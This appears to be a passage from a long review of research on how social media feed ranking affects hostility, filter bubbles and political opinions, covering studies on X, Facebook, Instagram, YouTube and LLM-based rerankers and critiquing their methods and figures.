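| Hostile tweets | 8.5% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Author's anger (0 to 4) | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Reader's happiness (0 to 4) | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.25 | 1.28 |
| Feeling about the other side (−2 to 2) | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.10 |

Ranking by stated preference removed most of the extra hostility and made readers happier than either existing feed did. But it did this almost entirely by dropping tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents remained about as common as under engagement ranking, and readers' feelings about those opponents didn't differ significantly between the two. Ranking by stated preference could therefore bring a feed closer to a filter bubble.

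The variant reduced hostility below the level in the chronological feed without the side effect of showing more like-minded tweets. It matched users' stated preferences just as well because it only chose among tweets that a user had rated equally.

Both simulations chose from a small pool of tweets. The two feeds shared two or three tweets on average, leaving about eighteen distinct tweets for ten places, so any ranking had to show more than half the pool. A platform choosing from 1,500 candidate tweets might find civil opponents whom users would welcome.

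Asking about tweets one at a time may also encourage one-sidedness. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) judged their feeds as a whole, weighing how diverse and balanced the perspectives were. Someone who wants a balanced feed could still answer "no" to each opposing tweet.

The case for ranking by stated preferences is stronger if people stand by those preferences afterwards. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares recommendations based on what people actually want with recommendations based on what they would ideally want. People chose the first kind more often and enjoyed them more, but with the second kind they felt they had spent their time better and were more inclined to use the service again.

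### Values and replies on X

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared feeds with what people say they care about in life. The researchers recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024, with quotas for party, gender and ethnicity. Participants rated the importance of 19 basic values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list, such as caring, tradition and societal security. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values expressed in posts.

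To measure amplification, the researchers took posts from the accounts each participant followed and estimated how the values in a post affected its chance of reaching the "For You" feed. Posts about security, tradition and following rules were more likely to reach it, while posts about caring, dependability and concern for others were less likely. For each participant, the researchers then ranked the 19 values by personal importance and by amplification, and compared the two orders using a rank correlation, which is 1 if they match and −1 if one reverses the other.

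The average match between the values X amplified and participants' own values was −0.150, so X tended to amplify what participants valued less. The match was −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans. A replication found −0.199 for Democrats and +0.037 for Republicans, so the mismatch for Democrats is consistent and the figure for Republicans is close to zero. By contrast, the match was 0.302 for posts from accounts that users followed, with no difference between the parties.

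These correlations are weak, and they don't measure hostility, since a post praising tradition can be friendly. The method also appears to estimate one set of amplification figures for all participants. If so, the gap between the parties may reflect X's feed favouring conservative values for everyone, rather than its algorithm having learned to provoke Democrats in particular.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the mismatch. They recorded which posts participants liked, reposted and replied to over 24 hours, then correlated the values in those posts with the participants' own.

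| Reaction | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People like and repost what matches their values, but Democrats replied slightly more often to posts that didn't match theirs. Replies were only 6.8% of reactions, yet X's 2023 code gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a like. A Democrat who argues with a post could therefore be shown more posts to argue with. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) goes too far in reporting that users engage more with content they disagree with, since the opposite is true of likes and reposts.

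The researchers had little data on replies. Their 961 labelled reactions came from 149 people, and at 6.8%, only about 65 would be replies. They write that the mechanism still needs a causal test.

404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, as saying that the ranking model's reply predictions had been the largest cause of "ragebait" in feeds. He said X had recently multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for friends' posts, which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Bier gave no data, but his statement suggests that changing a single weight can greatly affect how hostile a feed is. In December 2026, Mick reported that X had also begun checking for posts that fish for replies, which may no longer earn ranking points for those replies.

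Researchers have built a browser extension that re-ranks a feed by the user's own values. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found that when participants ranked their feeds this way, the order of posts was uncorrelated with X's. Epstein told 404 Media that such feeds could become "value echo chambers", much as the stated-preference feed lost posts from users' political opponents.

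### When a language model ranks the posts

A language model can rank posts according to written instructions, without learning from users' clicks. In *Polarization by Default*, Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sets of 100 posts from X, Bluesky or Reddit and asked for the best ten. When they asked for posts that would generate engagement, average toxicity (on a scale from 0 to 1) rose by 0.14 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.12 with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.03 with GPT-4o Mini. When they asked for informative posts, toxicity fell with all three. The models evidently associate engagement with hostility, although this reflects their training, not the behaviour of real users.

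Pagan and colleagues also report that the models favored polarized posts under nearly every instruction, even when told only to rank the posts. This finding is less secure because the polarization score may largely detect news, in which case the models simply favored news over posts about daily life. The average score was 0.45 on X, 0.80 on Bluesky and 0.82 on Reddit, almost exactly the share of posts about news and social concerns on each site (45%, 78% and 82%).

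In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026), three language models used real YouTube viewing histories to reorder the site's 30 sidebar suggestions to suit each viewer. The main analysis covers right-leaning viewing. In YouTube's own order, a video that shared the viewer's leaning had a 50% chance of ranking above one that didn't. The models raised this to between 59% and 71%, and two of the three also moved conspiratorial or extreme videos up the list.

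All three models ranked such videos lower when also instructed to demote them and broaden the selection, but the results were somewhat less relevant to the viewer's history. The danger a language model creates thus depends partly on the operator's instructions, since asking it to match a viewer's history produced something like a filter bubble, while asking for engagement produced hostility.

### The conflict with the network administrator

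In Chitra and Musco's model, the administrator reduces disagreement because the model assumes that people engage with what they agree with. If people also engage with what infuriates them, an administrator seeking engagement may instead increase contact between opponents, and so raise disagreement.

The two accounts also differ on how people respond to their opponents' posts. In Chitra and Musco's model, reading these posts moves people's opinions towards their opponents', so an operator that used them to provoke users would bring the two sides closer together. The rival account requires people to move further from the opinions they read, as in Araújo's simulations, or to dislike the people who wrote them more. A model that includes only opinions cannot represent that dislike.

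Audits offer some support for both versions of the operator. The doubling of cross-cutting tweets for left-leaning readers contradicts Chitra and Musco's version. But *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) found that, for 51 far-left users, ranking amplified tweets from far-left friends (accounts they followed) by 21.8%. It also estimated a fall of 11.2% for right-leaning friends, though that could be chance. Milli and colleagues' ranked feeds, unlike this audit's measurements, included strangers, so ranking may favour friends who agree with a user and also bring in strangers who infuriate them.

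The reactions on X fit this mixture. A model that learns from likes and reposts tends to behave like Chitra and Musco's administrator, while one that learns from replies may behave in the opposite way. Which tendency is stronger depends partly on how much weight the ranking gives each reaction.

### From promoted posts to changed opinions

An audit can establish that ranking promotes hostile posts without showing that those posts change anybody. Milli and colleagues came closest to showing this by asking how each tweet affected readers' feelings, but a reader who feels worse about the other party after a tweet may soon forget it. Researchers also can't add up these answers to measure lasting change, because someone who already despises the other party can report feeling worse after many tweets and end the year with the same opinion. Readers said that about 60% of the political tweets in the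 ranked feeds hadn't changed their view of the other side at all.

Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one may also miss part of the harm. Operators influence whom users follow, which affects both feeds. Writers who learn from ranking that anger spreads will also write more angry posts, and because these appear in both feeds, an audit doesn't count them as an effect of ranking.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran a seven-week field experiment on X in 2023, described in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They found that switching from a chronological to an algorithmic feed moved users towards more conservative positions.

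## Experiments that switch the feed algorithm off or on

An earlier and much larger experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no effect of ranking on political attitudes. In that experiment, researchers turned ranking off for people who were used to it. Gauthier and colleagues did the same on X, but they also turned ranking on for people who had not been using it, and only turning it on changed opinions.

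### Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 American election, academics and researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran several experiments together. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the one that replaced ranked feeds with chronological ones. The researchers placed invitations at the top of users' feeds in August 2020, and about 40,000 people took part, according to a news story reposted by plawiuk (2023), *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds*. From September 24 to December 23, a random group saw the newest posts first while the others kept the usual feed. The researchers predicted that chronological feeds would reduce opinion polarization and affective polarization, and that people would learn less about the campaign and participate less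 in politics.

People with chronological feeds soon used the platforms less. Eckles (2023), in *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions*, reports that time spent on Facebook fell by 21%. Eckles, a former Facebook employee, had guessed 8%. He suspects that people who log in less also post less, receive fewer likes and comments, and so log in even less. Some of the time went to other platforms. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that use of TikTok rose by 36% and YouTube by 20%.

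The mix of sources on Facebook also changed. Iyer quotes the figures in the first two rows of the table, and the third row is the remainder.

| Share of the Facebook feed | Ranked | Chronological |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% |
| Cross-cutting sources | 20.7% | 18.7% |
| Everything else, mostly moderate or mixed sources | 25.6% | 33.2% |

This is an unusual filter bubble because ranking gave people more content from the other side as well as their own, and less from the middle. Like-minded posts outnumbered cross-cutting ones by about 2.6 to 1 in both feeds.

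When Facebook's feed was chronological instead of ranked, the share of uncivil posts fell by almost half, but the share from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. In an interview with Grossmann (2023), *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, Andrew Guess points out that untrustworthy sources had supplied less than 3% of the ranked feed. Users of the chronological feed also saw a higher share of political news and spent less time looking at the feed. If some of these changes calm people and others divide them, the effects could cancel out.

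### How small an effect the study could detect

Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on opinion polarization, affective polarization, political knowledge or the other main attitudes. How much this rules out depends on the study's precision. Eckles reports that the standard errors for survey outcomes were 0.01 standard deviations or more, where a standard deviation is the typical spread in people's answers. One published interval implies a standard error of about 0.013. The 95% confidence interval then extends

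*1.96 × 0.013 ≈ 0.026*

standard deviations to either side of the estimate. If the gap in warmth towards the two parties has a standard deviation of 35 points, for example, that margin is about one point on a scale of 100. Psychologists often call an effect of 0.1 standard deviations small, and this study would very probably have detected one of that size.

The experiment could easily have missed a smaller effect. Eckles had predicted effects of at most 0.02 standard deviations, which are too small to distinguish reliably from zero with this precision. An effect of that size over three months would be trivial if it grew no further, but would matter more if it built up over ten years.

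Eckles's figures come from unweighted results, which describe only the volunteers. Among them, chronological feeds reduced knowledge of the news by 0.035 standard deviations (interval −0.061 to −0.008). The study's main estimates weight the participants to resemble American users in general, because the volunteers were unusually keen users. These estimates show no significant effect on knowledge, but the weighting makes them less precise.

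Guess told Grossmann that three months is long for an experiment in political communication but short compared with the years many participants had already spent on Facebook. Iyer notes that participants' friends kept their ranked feeds and could pass on what they saw there. Munger writes in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that Instagram became far more algorithmic in the summer of 2021, in response to TikTok. The experiment therefore removed a milder form of ranking than Instagram's users have had since.

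### Feeds without reshared posts

If viral posts are the problem, a chronological feed is a poor remedy because it still shows them whenever a friend reshares them. In *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), the same team addressed this more directly by removing all reshared posts from a random group's Facebook feeds for three months.

The share of posts from friends fell by 10 percentage points, and posts from groups filled most of the gap. Time on Facebook fell by only about 5%, judging by the averages Iyer gives. Like-minded sources fell from 53.7% of the feed to 51.1% and cross-cutting sources from 20.7% to 19.7%, while moderate sources rose from 22.6% to 26.2%. People saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on fewer partisan stories.

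Polarization again did not change significantly. For affective polarization, Eckles gives an unweighted interval from −0.005 to 0.030 standard deviations. So removing viral posts may have made people slightly more hostile to the other party, but it is unlikely to have reduced their hostility by even the 0.02 standard deviations that Eckles had expected.

Participants did become worse at recognizing recent news events, though this may not hold for Facebook users generally. According to Guess, this happened because most political news on Facebook arrives through reshares, and reliable outlets are even more common among reshared posts than elsewhere in the feed. Removing reshares therefore cut off much of people's news along with some falsehoods. In a third experiment in the project, Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content, which also had no measurable effect on attitudes.

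### The emergency measures of 2020

An experiment of this kind needs a stable ranked feed for comparison, but Meta changed Facebook's feed partway through the study. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures during the study to limit false claims of voter fraud after the election. Guess and colleagues had not reported these measures. Their control group was meant to represent ordinary ranking but had emergency ranking for part of the time.

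Bagchi and colleagues looked for the effects of the emergency measures in a separate Facebook dataset that counts views of widely shared links. Between November 3, 2020 and March 8, 2021, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower. The original study found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in ranked feeds than in chronological ones, so the emergency measures could account for much of that difference.

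If the measures cut the untrustworthy share of ranked feeds by 24% during the period of lower views, which covers 51 of the experiment's 91 days, and left chronological feeds unchanged, then ordinary ranking would have shown people roughly 32% less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed. If the measures had applied throughout the experiment, the figure would be about 22%. In both cases, ranking still reduces misinformation, but by less than the study reported. These estimates are crude because the two datasets define untrustworthy content differently and the amount of election misinformation in circulation was also changing.

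Guess and colleagues had already cautioned that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Bagchi and colleagues consider this caveat insufficient because the ranking system changed during the study. The journal's editors, Thorp and Vinson (2024), responded to the criticism in an editorial, *Context matters in social media*. According to a Wall Street Journal story excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, the editorial said that the measures may have swayed the paper's conclusions.

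Bagchi and colleagues measured exposure to news, not attitudes, so their criticism does not show that the results on polarization were wrong, but it does make those results harder to generalize. If Facebook's ordinary ranking divides people and the emergency version did so less, comparing the emergency version with a chronological feed would understate the harm of the ordinary ranking. Nobody outside Meta can estimate by how much, because the company has not published the timing and effects of most of the emergency measures.

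### Meta's part in the research

Meta also paid for the project, and 12 of the original paper's co-authors were Meta employees, according to University College Dublin, where one of the critics works. Meta says in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that it did not pay the outside academics and that they had full intellectual independence.

Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the collaboration for three years and sat in on more than 500 hours of meetings. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he calls the studies rigorous and trustworthy but describes them as "independence by permission". The academics made the final decisions on design, analysis and wording. Meta kept the raw data on individual users, rejected proposals for new kinds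 of feed changes, and guided the order in which the team wrote its papers.

Meta's researchers had told Wagner that the feed experiments were the least likely to show large effects, and these experiments were among the first to be published. Wagner notes that there may be an innocent explanation, since experiments are quicker to analyse. Another episode is harder to interpret. Some of the academics asked for data on who was connected to whom and were refused. After the journal had accepted their paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that another team in the project was using a different kind of network data.

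None of this gives much reason to distrust the results, since the academics registered their plans in advance and checked the code. The worry is about the questions the project left out. An operator that allows tests of a chronological feed but not of newly designed ones limits what researchers can learn about better ways of ranking. Meta also claimed more in public than the results supported. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at the company, said the results added to research showing little evidence that key features of its platforms alone cause harmful affective polarization. Wagner and the journal *Science* objected to his interpretation.

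### Turning ranking on at X

Gauthier and colleagues did not need X's permission to run their experiment, because X already let users choose between a ranked "For You" feed and a chronological "Following" feed. In July 2023 they recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month, through the polling company YouGov. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid participants to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 4,965 also completed the second. About 85% of this second group said they had kept to the assigned feed always or most of the time.

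Before the experiment, 76% of the participants used the default, ranked feed. Random assignment therefore produced two experiments. In one, 580 participants switched from a chronological feed to the ranked feed, and 626 kept the chronological feed. In the other, 1,841 switched from the ranked feed to a chronological one, and 1,918 kept the ranked feed. The table shows the difference between switchers and stayers in standard deviations, with an asterisk where it is significant at the 5% level.

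| Outcome | Turning ranking on | Turning ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.140* | −0.055 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.111* | +0.035 |
| Belief that investigating Trump is unacceptable | +0.083* | 0.000 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.123* | +0.007 |
| Index of all the policy and news attitudes | +0.124* | +0.017 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | −0.004 | +0.002 |

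The index is the most reliable of the attitude measures, because testing many questions separately will produce some significant differences by chance. The 95% interval for the effect of turning ranking on is 0.04 to 0.21 on the index. Of the people who switched to the ranked feed, 25.2% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who kept the chronological feed.

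The estimated effects on partisanship and affective polarization are close to zero and precise. The published figures imply that turning ranking on changed this measure by less than about 0.04 standard deviations in either direction. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalty is too stable to change in a few weeks, whereas opinions on current events change more easily. However, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) found that affective polarization did change when researchers reordered hostile posts.

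To see what ranking had changed, the researchers used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts in each feed for several hundred participants, and a language model labelled the posts. Conservative posts rose from 14.6% of the chronological feeds to 17.1% of the ranked ones, and liberal posts rose from 32.0% to 33.0%. Ranking changed the sources of posts more than their political leaning, with news organizations' share falling from 26.7% to 11.3% and political activists' share rising from 21.5% to 27.3%.

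Ranking raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% among Democrats and from 52.4% to 54.2% among Republicans and independents, so it did not simply give partisans more of what they agreed with. The rise among Democrats resembles the increase in cross-cutting tweets that Milli and colleagues found for left-leaning readers. The changes in conservative share seem small for something that caused a measurable change of opinion. The loss of more than half the news posts may have mattered as much, but the experiment changed the whole feed at once, so it can't separate the two effects.

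It is also unclear why X's feed favoured conservatives. Posts in the ranked feeds had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feeds. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the shift is a by-product of ranking for engagement at a time when the most engaging political posts happened to be conservative. On that view, the same system could push users to the left in another country or year. Gauthier and colleagues also mention the preferences of a platform's owner as a possible explanation, and their data fit either one.

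### Why turning it off did nothing

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the asymmetry arises from the accounts people follow. The ranked feed shows users posts from accounts they don't follow, and they start following some of them. If they later return to a chronological feed, they still follow those accounts and keep seeing their posts.

The researchers tested this with 2,387 participants who shared which accounts they followed. People who switched to the ranked feed became 0.18 standard deviations more likely to follow conservative activists, but no more likely to follow liberal accounts. People who switched to the chronological feed did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed. The researchers also found that if the first group had gone back to "Following", the share of posts by conservative accounts in their feeds would have been 9 percentage points higher than in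 the feeds of people who had never left it.

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) shows the same limit in a simulation. The simulated chronological feed shows users only opinion leaders they have retweeted before. Engagement falls on average and spreads more evenly among those leaders, but the set of leaders does not change.

The asymmetry between turning ranking on and turning it off is unlikely to be due to chance. A significant result next to a non-significant one is weak evidence of a difference, because the second may just be noisy, so the two estimates have to be compared directly. If turning ranking off exactly reversed the effect of turning it on, the index should have moved by −0.124. It moved by +0.017, and the published P value implies an interval of about −0.03 to 0.06. Combining both estimates puts the departure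 from exact reversal at 0.14, with an interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.24.

Group size doesn't explain the null result either. The null estimate, for turning ranking off, used data from about 3,760 people, while the positive estimate, for turning it on, used data from only about 1,200, so the null result is the more precise of the two. Statistically significant estimates from small samples tend to be too large, so the real effect of turning ranking on could be nearer to 0.04 than to 0.12.

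The harder problem is that the two effects come from different people. Those who began with a chronological feed had actively chosen it. They were slightly older, more often had a college degree (63% versus 56%) and more often used X for serious news (73% versus 68%). Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other on characteristics like these, and the asymmetry remained. But reweighting can't correct for traits that nobody measured. For example, people who stay with the default may pay little attention to political posts. Ranking would then never have influenced them, and removing it would change nothing. That would produce the same results even if the accounts they follow had no lasting effect.

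The average answers of the four groups offer a further clue.

| | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed ranked | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Negative view of Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

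On all four measures, the people who stayed with a chronological feed differ from the other three groups, which resemble one another. We would expect this pattern if ranking has a lasting effect, because everyone in those three groups had recently used the ranked feed. The pattern is only suggestive, because the people in the first two columns had chosen a different feed from those in the last two.

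The share of people following at least one conservative account rose by 3.7 percentage points, or about ten of the 270 switchers whose accounts the researchers could examine. If those ten had produced the whole shift in the index, each would have had to move by more than three standard deviations. Most of the change during the seven weeks must therefore have come from reading the ranked feed itself, and the new accounts can at best help to explain why a change lasts. This yes-or-no measure may miss some of the accounts' influence, however, because it ignores how many conservative accounts people follow and how often those accounts post.

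The other difficulty is that ranking began in 2016, so many people in the chronological group had probably used it before. If its effects last, these people should already have shown them when the experiment began, so the switch would have changed less. This objection is weaker if the ranked feed of 2023 differed substantially from earlier versions, or if these users had stopped using it early.

A cleaner test would randomly assign new users to one of the two feeds, or remove ranking from people who had just received it and see whether their opinions returned to what they had been. Until someone runs such a test, lasting effects and a difference between the two kinds of user are both plausible explanations of the asymmetry.

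### What a null result from switching off can show

If a ranked feed has lasting effects, the experiment on Facebook and Instagram may have missed them. For example, a user's ranked feed might introduce her to thirty partisan pages and shift her opinions by 0.1 standard deviations. If researchers switch her to a chronological feed years later, and she still follows those pages and holds the same opinions, they will record an effect of zero. This correctly measures what happens when someone like her loses ranking. To measure what ranking did to her in the first place, researchers would need to compare her with a similar person who never had it.

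Guess and colleagues tested only the effect of switching the algorithm off, because their participants were already using ranked feeds. Several campaigners were proposing chronological feeds at the time, and the results are good evidence that such a change would not quickly reduce polarization. They are much weaker evidence that Facebook's ranking never polarized anybody.

The results from X do not show that Facebook's feed algorithm affected users' political attitudes in 2020. X's users in 2023 saw far more politics and many more posts from strangers than Facebook's users in 2020, who saw mainly posts from friends, pages and groups. The effects on X were on policy priorities and views of events in the news. On affective polarization, where the two studies overlap most closely, neither found a significant effect. Gauthier and colleagues point out that one of the experiments in which people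 left Facebook altogether reduced political polarization. That would make sense if the accounts people follow contribute to polarization, since a chronological feed still shows posts from those accounts.

### A shift to the right and the distance between camps

The shift on X is political influence, but it polarizes users only if one camp moves more than the other. The table again uses the four imaginary people with opinions of −0.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. In each row below the first, the average opinion moves to the right by 0.05.

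| Who moves | Opinions afterwards | Opinion polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | −0.4, −0.2, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Everyone, by 0.05 | −0.35, −0.15, 0.25, 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Only the two on the right, by 0.1 | −0.4, −0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.53 |
| Only the two on the left, by 0.1 | −0.3, −0.1, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.29 |

An average effect such as 0.12 could come from any of the three kinds of movement. When Gauthier and colleagues divided their participants by party, the change appeared to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved. This pattern is closest to the third row, and it suggests that X's feed may have widened the gap between the camps on these issues, though it didn't change how they felt about each other. But if independents began near the middle, their move to the right could have brought them closer to Republicans as well as taking them further from Democrats.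 The researchers warn that their sample is too small for reliable comparisons between such groups. The experiment that found an effect had only about 1,200 people, so dividing them by party leaves a few hundred on each side of every comparison.

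## Experiments that change the political mix of content

Replacing Facebook's ranked feed with a chronological one changed many things but left the ratio of like-minded to cross-cutting posts at about 2.6 to 1. The filter bubble claim is about that ratio, so the most direct test is to change the ratio while holding everything else as steady as possible.

### Less from one's own side

Nyhan and colleagues ran such a test on Facebook as part of the same project with Meta, and they also needed the company's permission. From September 24 to December 23, 2020, the platform ranked down posts from every friend, page and group that shared a participant's politics, for a random half of the participants. The demotion covered all posts, political or not, because even a friend's holiday photos can signal the friend's politics. The researchers chose the strongest demotion that didn't leave some users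 with an almost empty feed, and they analysed 23,377 people who answered at least one survey after the election.

The table shows the average feed in each group, with the difference in standard deviations and its 95% confidence interval.

| Share of the feed | Usual feed | Fewer like-minded posts | Difference (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% | −0.77 (−0.80 to −0.75) |
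| Cross-cutting sources | 20.7% | 27.9% | 0.43 (0.40 to 0.46) |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% | 0.68 (0.65 to 0.71) |
| Uncivil posts | 3.15% | 2.81% | −0.15 (−0.18 to −0.13) |
| Sources that repeatedly post misinformation | 0.76% | 0.55% | −0.10 (−0.13 to −0.08) |

The ratio of like-minded to cross-cutting content fell to 1.3 to 1. Time spent on Facebook did not change significantly (−0.02, interval −0.05 to 0.004). People were 0.13 standard deviations (0.08 to 0.17) more likely to comment on or reshare the like-minded posts they still saw, which partly made up for the missing ones. They were also slightly less likely to engage with each cross-cutting post.

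None of the eight attitudes the researchers had chosen in advance, including affective polarization, ideological extremity, and belief in claims that suited people's own party, changed significantly. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the data exclude effects larger than about 0.1. The eighth, for how consistently people's votes and ratings of candidates matched their ideology, was 0.056, with a plausible range of 0.001 to 0.111. This is the opposite of what the filter bubble theory predicts, because people who saw less from their own side were slightly more consistent. None of the 272 estimates for subgroups, such as people with strong ideologies or very one-sided feeds, was significant after correction for the number of tests.

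The treatment removed less political content than the table suggests. The average participant with the usual feed saw 267 posts a day. If 6.9% of them were political and 55% of those came from like-minded sources, as for the median Facebook user, that makes about ten like-minded political posts a day, of which the treatment removed three or four. This estimate is rough because the participants saw more like-minded political content than most users. Still, it fits one explanation Nyhan and colleagues offer for their result, that politics is a small part of Facebook and Facebook is a small part of what people read and hear. Whether the mix has little power or Facebook just contains too little politics matters a great deal for the theory, but not for an operator deciding whether to diversify its feed.

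### Tilted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content because they thought increasing it might do harm, but they warn that an increase may not have the equal and opposite effect. On X, switching on algorithmic ranking changed opinions but switching it off did not, so reducing like-minded content may be a less informative test than increasing it.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested an increase in one-sided recommendations. The researchers built a website that looked like YouTube and used real YouTube videos and recommendations. Each participant began with an assigned video and then chose the next from four suggestions, up to five videos in all. For some participants, three of the four suggestions took the same side as the video they had just watched,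 while for the others the suggestions were split evenly between the two sides.

One study was about gun control and two were about the minimum wage. Participants answered questions on the issue about a week before watching and again immediately afterward, and the researchers used the earlier answers to classify them as liberals, moderates or conservatives. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, while moderates started with one from a randomly chosen side. The researchers recruited 8,883 people across these three studies and a fourth. The analyses of the first three studies cover 6,044 people, after the researchers excluded those who took part twice or didn't engage.

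The tilt raised the liberal share of the videos liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered that share among conservatives by 12. If people had picked at random, the share would have shifted by about 12 points. In one study, the tilt also made moderates who had begun with a liberal video stay on the site 7.3 minutes longer. In another, it made those who had begun with a conservative video leave 4.9 minutes sooner. The average visit lasted 23 minutes.

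Opinions moved much less. Three studies with four groups each (liberals, conservatives, and moderates with either starting video) give twelve estimates of how the tilt affected views on the issue, and ten were not significant. The other two came from the third study, which was the largest. On an index from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the tilt moved conservatives 0.03 to the right, and moderates who had begun with a conservative video 0.05. A shift of 0.04 would result if 16% of people moved one step on every five-point question. Both effects are small, but they remained significant after correction for multiple tests and go in the direction that the filter bubble theory predicts. The claim in the study's abstract of "no detectable polarizing effects" is therefore slightly too strong.

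The difference in viewing was also too small for even persuasive videos to have had much effect. Each participant had at most four choices, so 12 percentage points amounts to about half a video for a conservative, and 6 points to about a quarter of a video for a liberal.

Persuasion was detectable on the site when the difference was larger. Among moderates who got tilted suggestions, those who began with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who began with a liberal one. With balanced suggestions, the starting video had no discernible effect on their opinions.

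In the fourth study, participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage, much as with autoplay. Some sequences grew more extreme and others did not, which tested the idea that YouTube leads viewers down a "rabbit hole". The two kinds of sequence had the same effect on opinions, although almost 90% of participants said they had learned something.

Liu and colleagues stress that they tested one sitting and two issues, and that they can't rule out effects from months or years of viewing, or effects on a small group of susceptible people. Their recommendations also didn't adapt to each viewer's history, as YouTube's do. They answer the objection that 23 minutes is too short with a review of a decade of experiments on media and opinion in the journal that published their work. The median exposure was 101 seconds, and many of those experiments found clear effects. The review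 is good evidence that a short session can persuade people, but it doesn't address the view that feeds influence people through repetition.

### More from the other side

The obvious remedy for a filter bubble is to show people more of what their political opponents say. Two field experiments tried this, and their results seem to contradict each other.

For *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018), Bail, Argyle and colleagues surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. In late 2017 they offered a random group of these users $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without revealing what it would post. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organizations and campaign groups on the other side. The researchers used weekly quizzes, worth up to $18 in total,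 to check whether people were reading the messages.

The researchers measured opinions with ten policy questions on a seven-point scale. Republicans who received the offer were 0.12 points more conservative than Republicans who didn't, with an interval of about 0.03 to 0.21 implied by the published test statistic. Democrats who received it were 0.02 points more liberal, with an interval from 0.07 more liberal to 0.03 more conservative. The two parties' reactions differ by about 0.10 points, with an interval that just includes zero. These Republicans fairly clearly moved away from what they read, but the evidence that they did so more than Democrats is weaker.

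Bail and colleagues also report that the effect increases with attention, reaching 0.60 points for Republicans who answered every quiz question correctly. This adds little to the evidence, because an estimate of this kind assumes that the account changed only the people who complied, and so roughly divides the overall effect by their share. Only 53 of the 316 treated Republicans (17%) answered everything correctly, and dividing the overall effect of 0.12 by 0.17 gives about 0.7, which is enough to account for the larger estimate.

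*Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2021) describes an experiment conducted on Facebook in February and March 2018. Levy invited some American users to follow four liberal news outlets, such as MSNBC, and others to follow four conservative ones, such as Fox News. A control group received no invitation. Levy did not pay anyone to accept, and about half of those invited followed at least one outlet. Facebook's algorithm then determined which of the outlets' posts they saw. In a 2019 working paper with the same title, Levy reports that 37,492 people entered the experiment and 17,629 answered a second survey about two months later.

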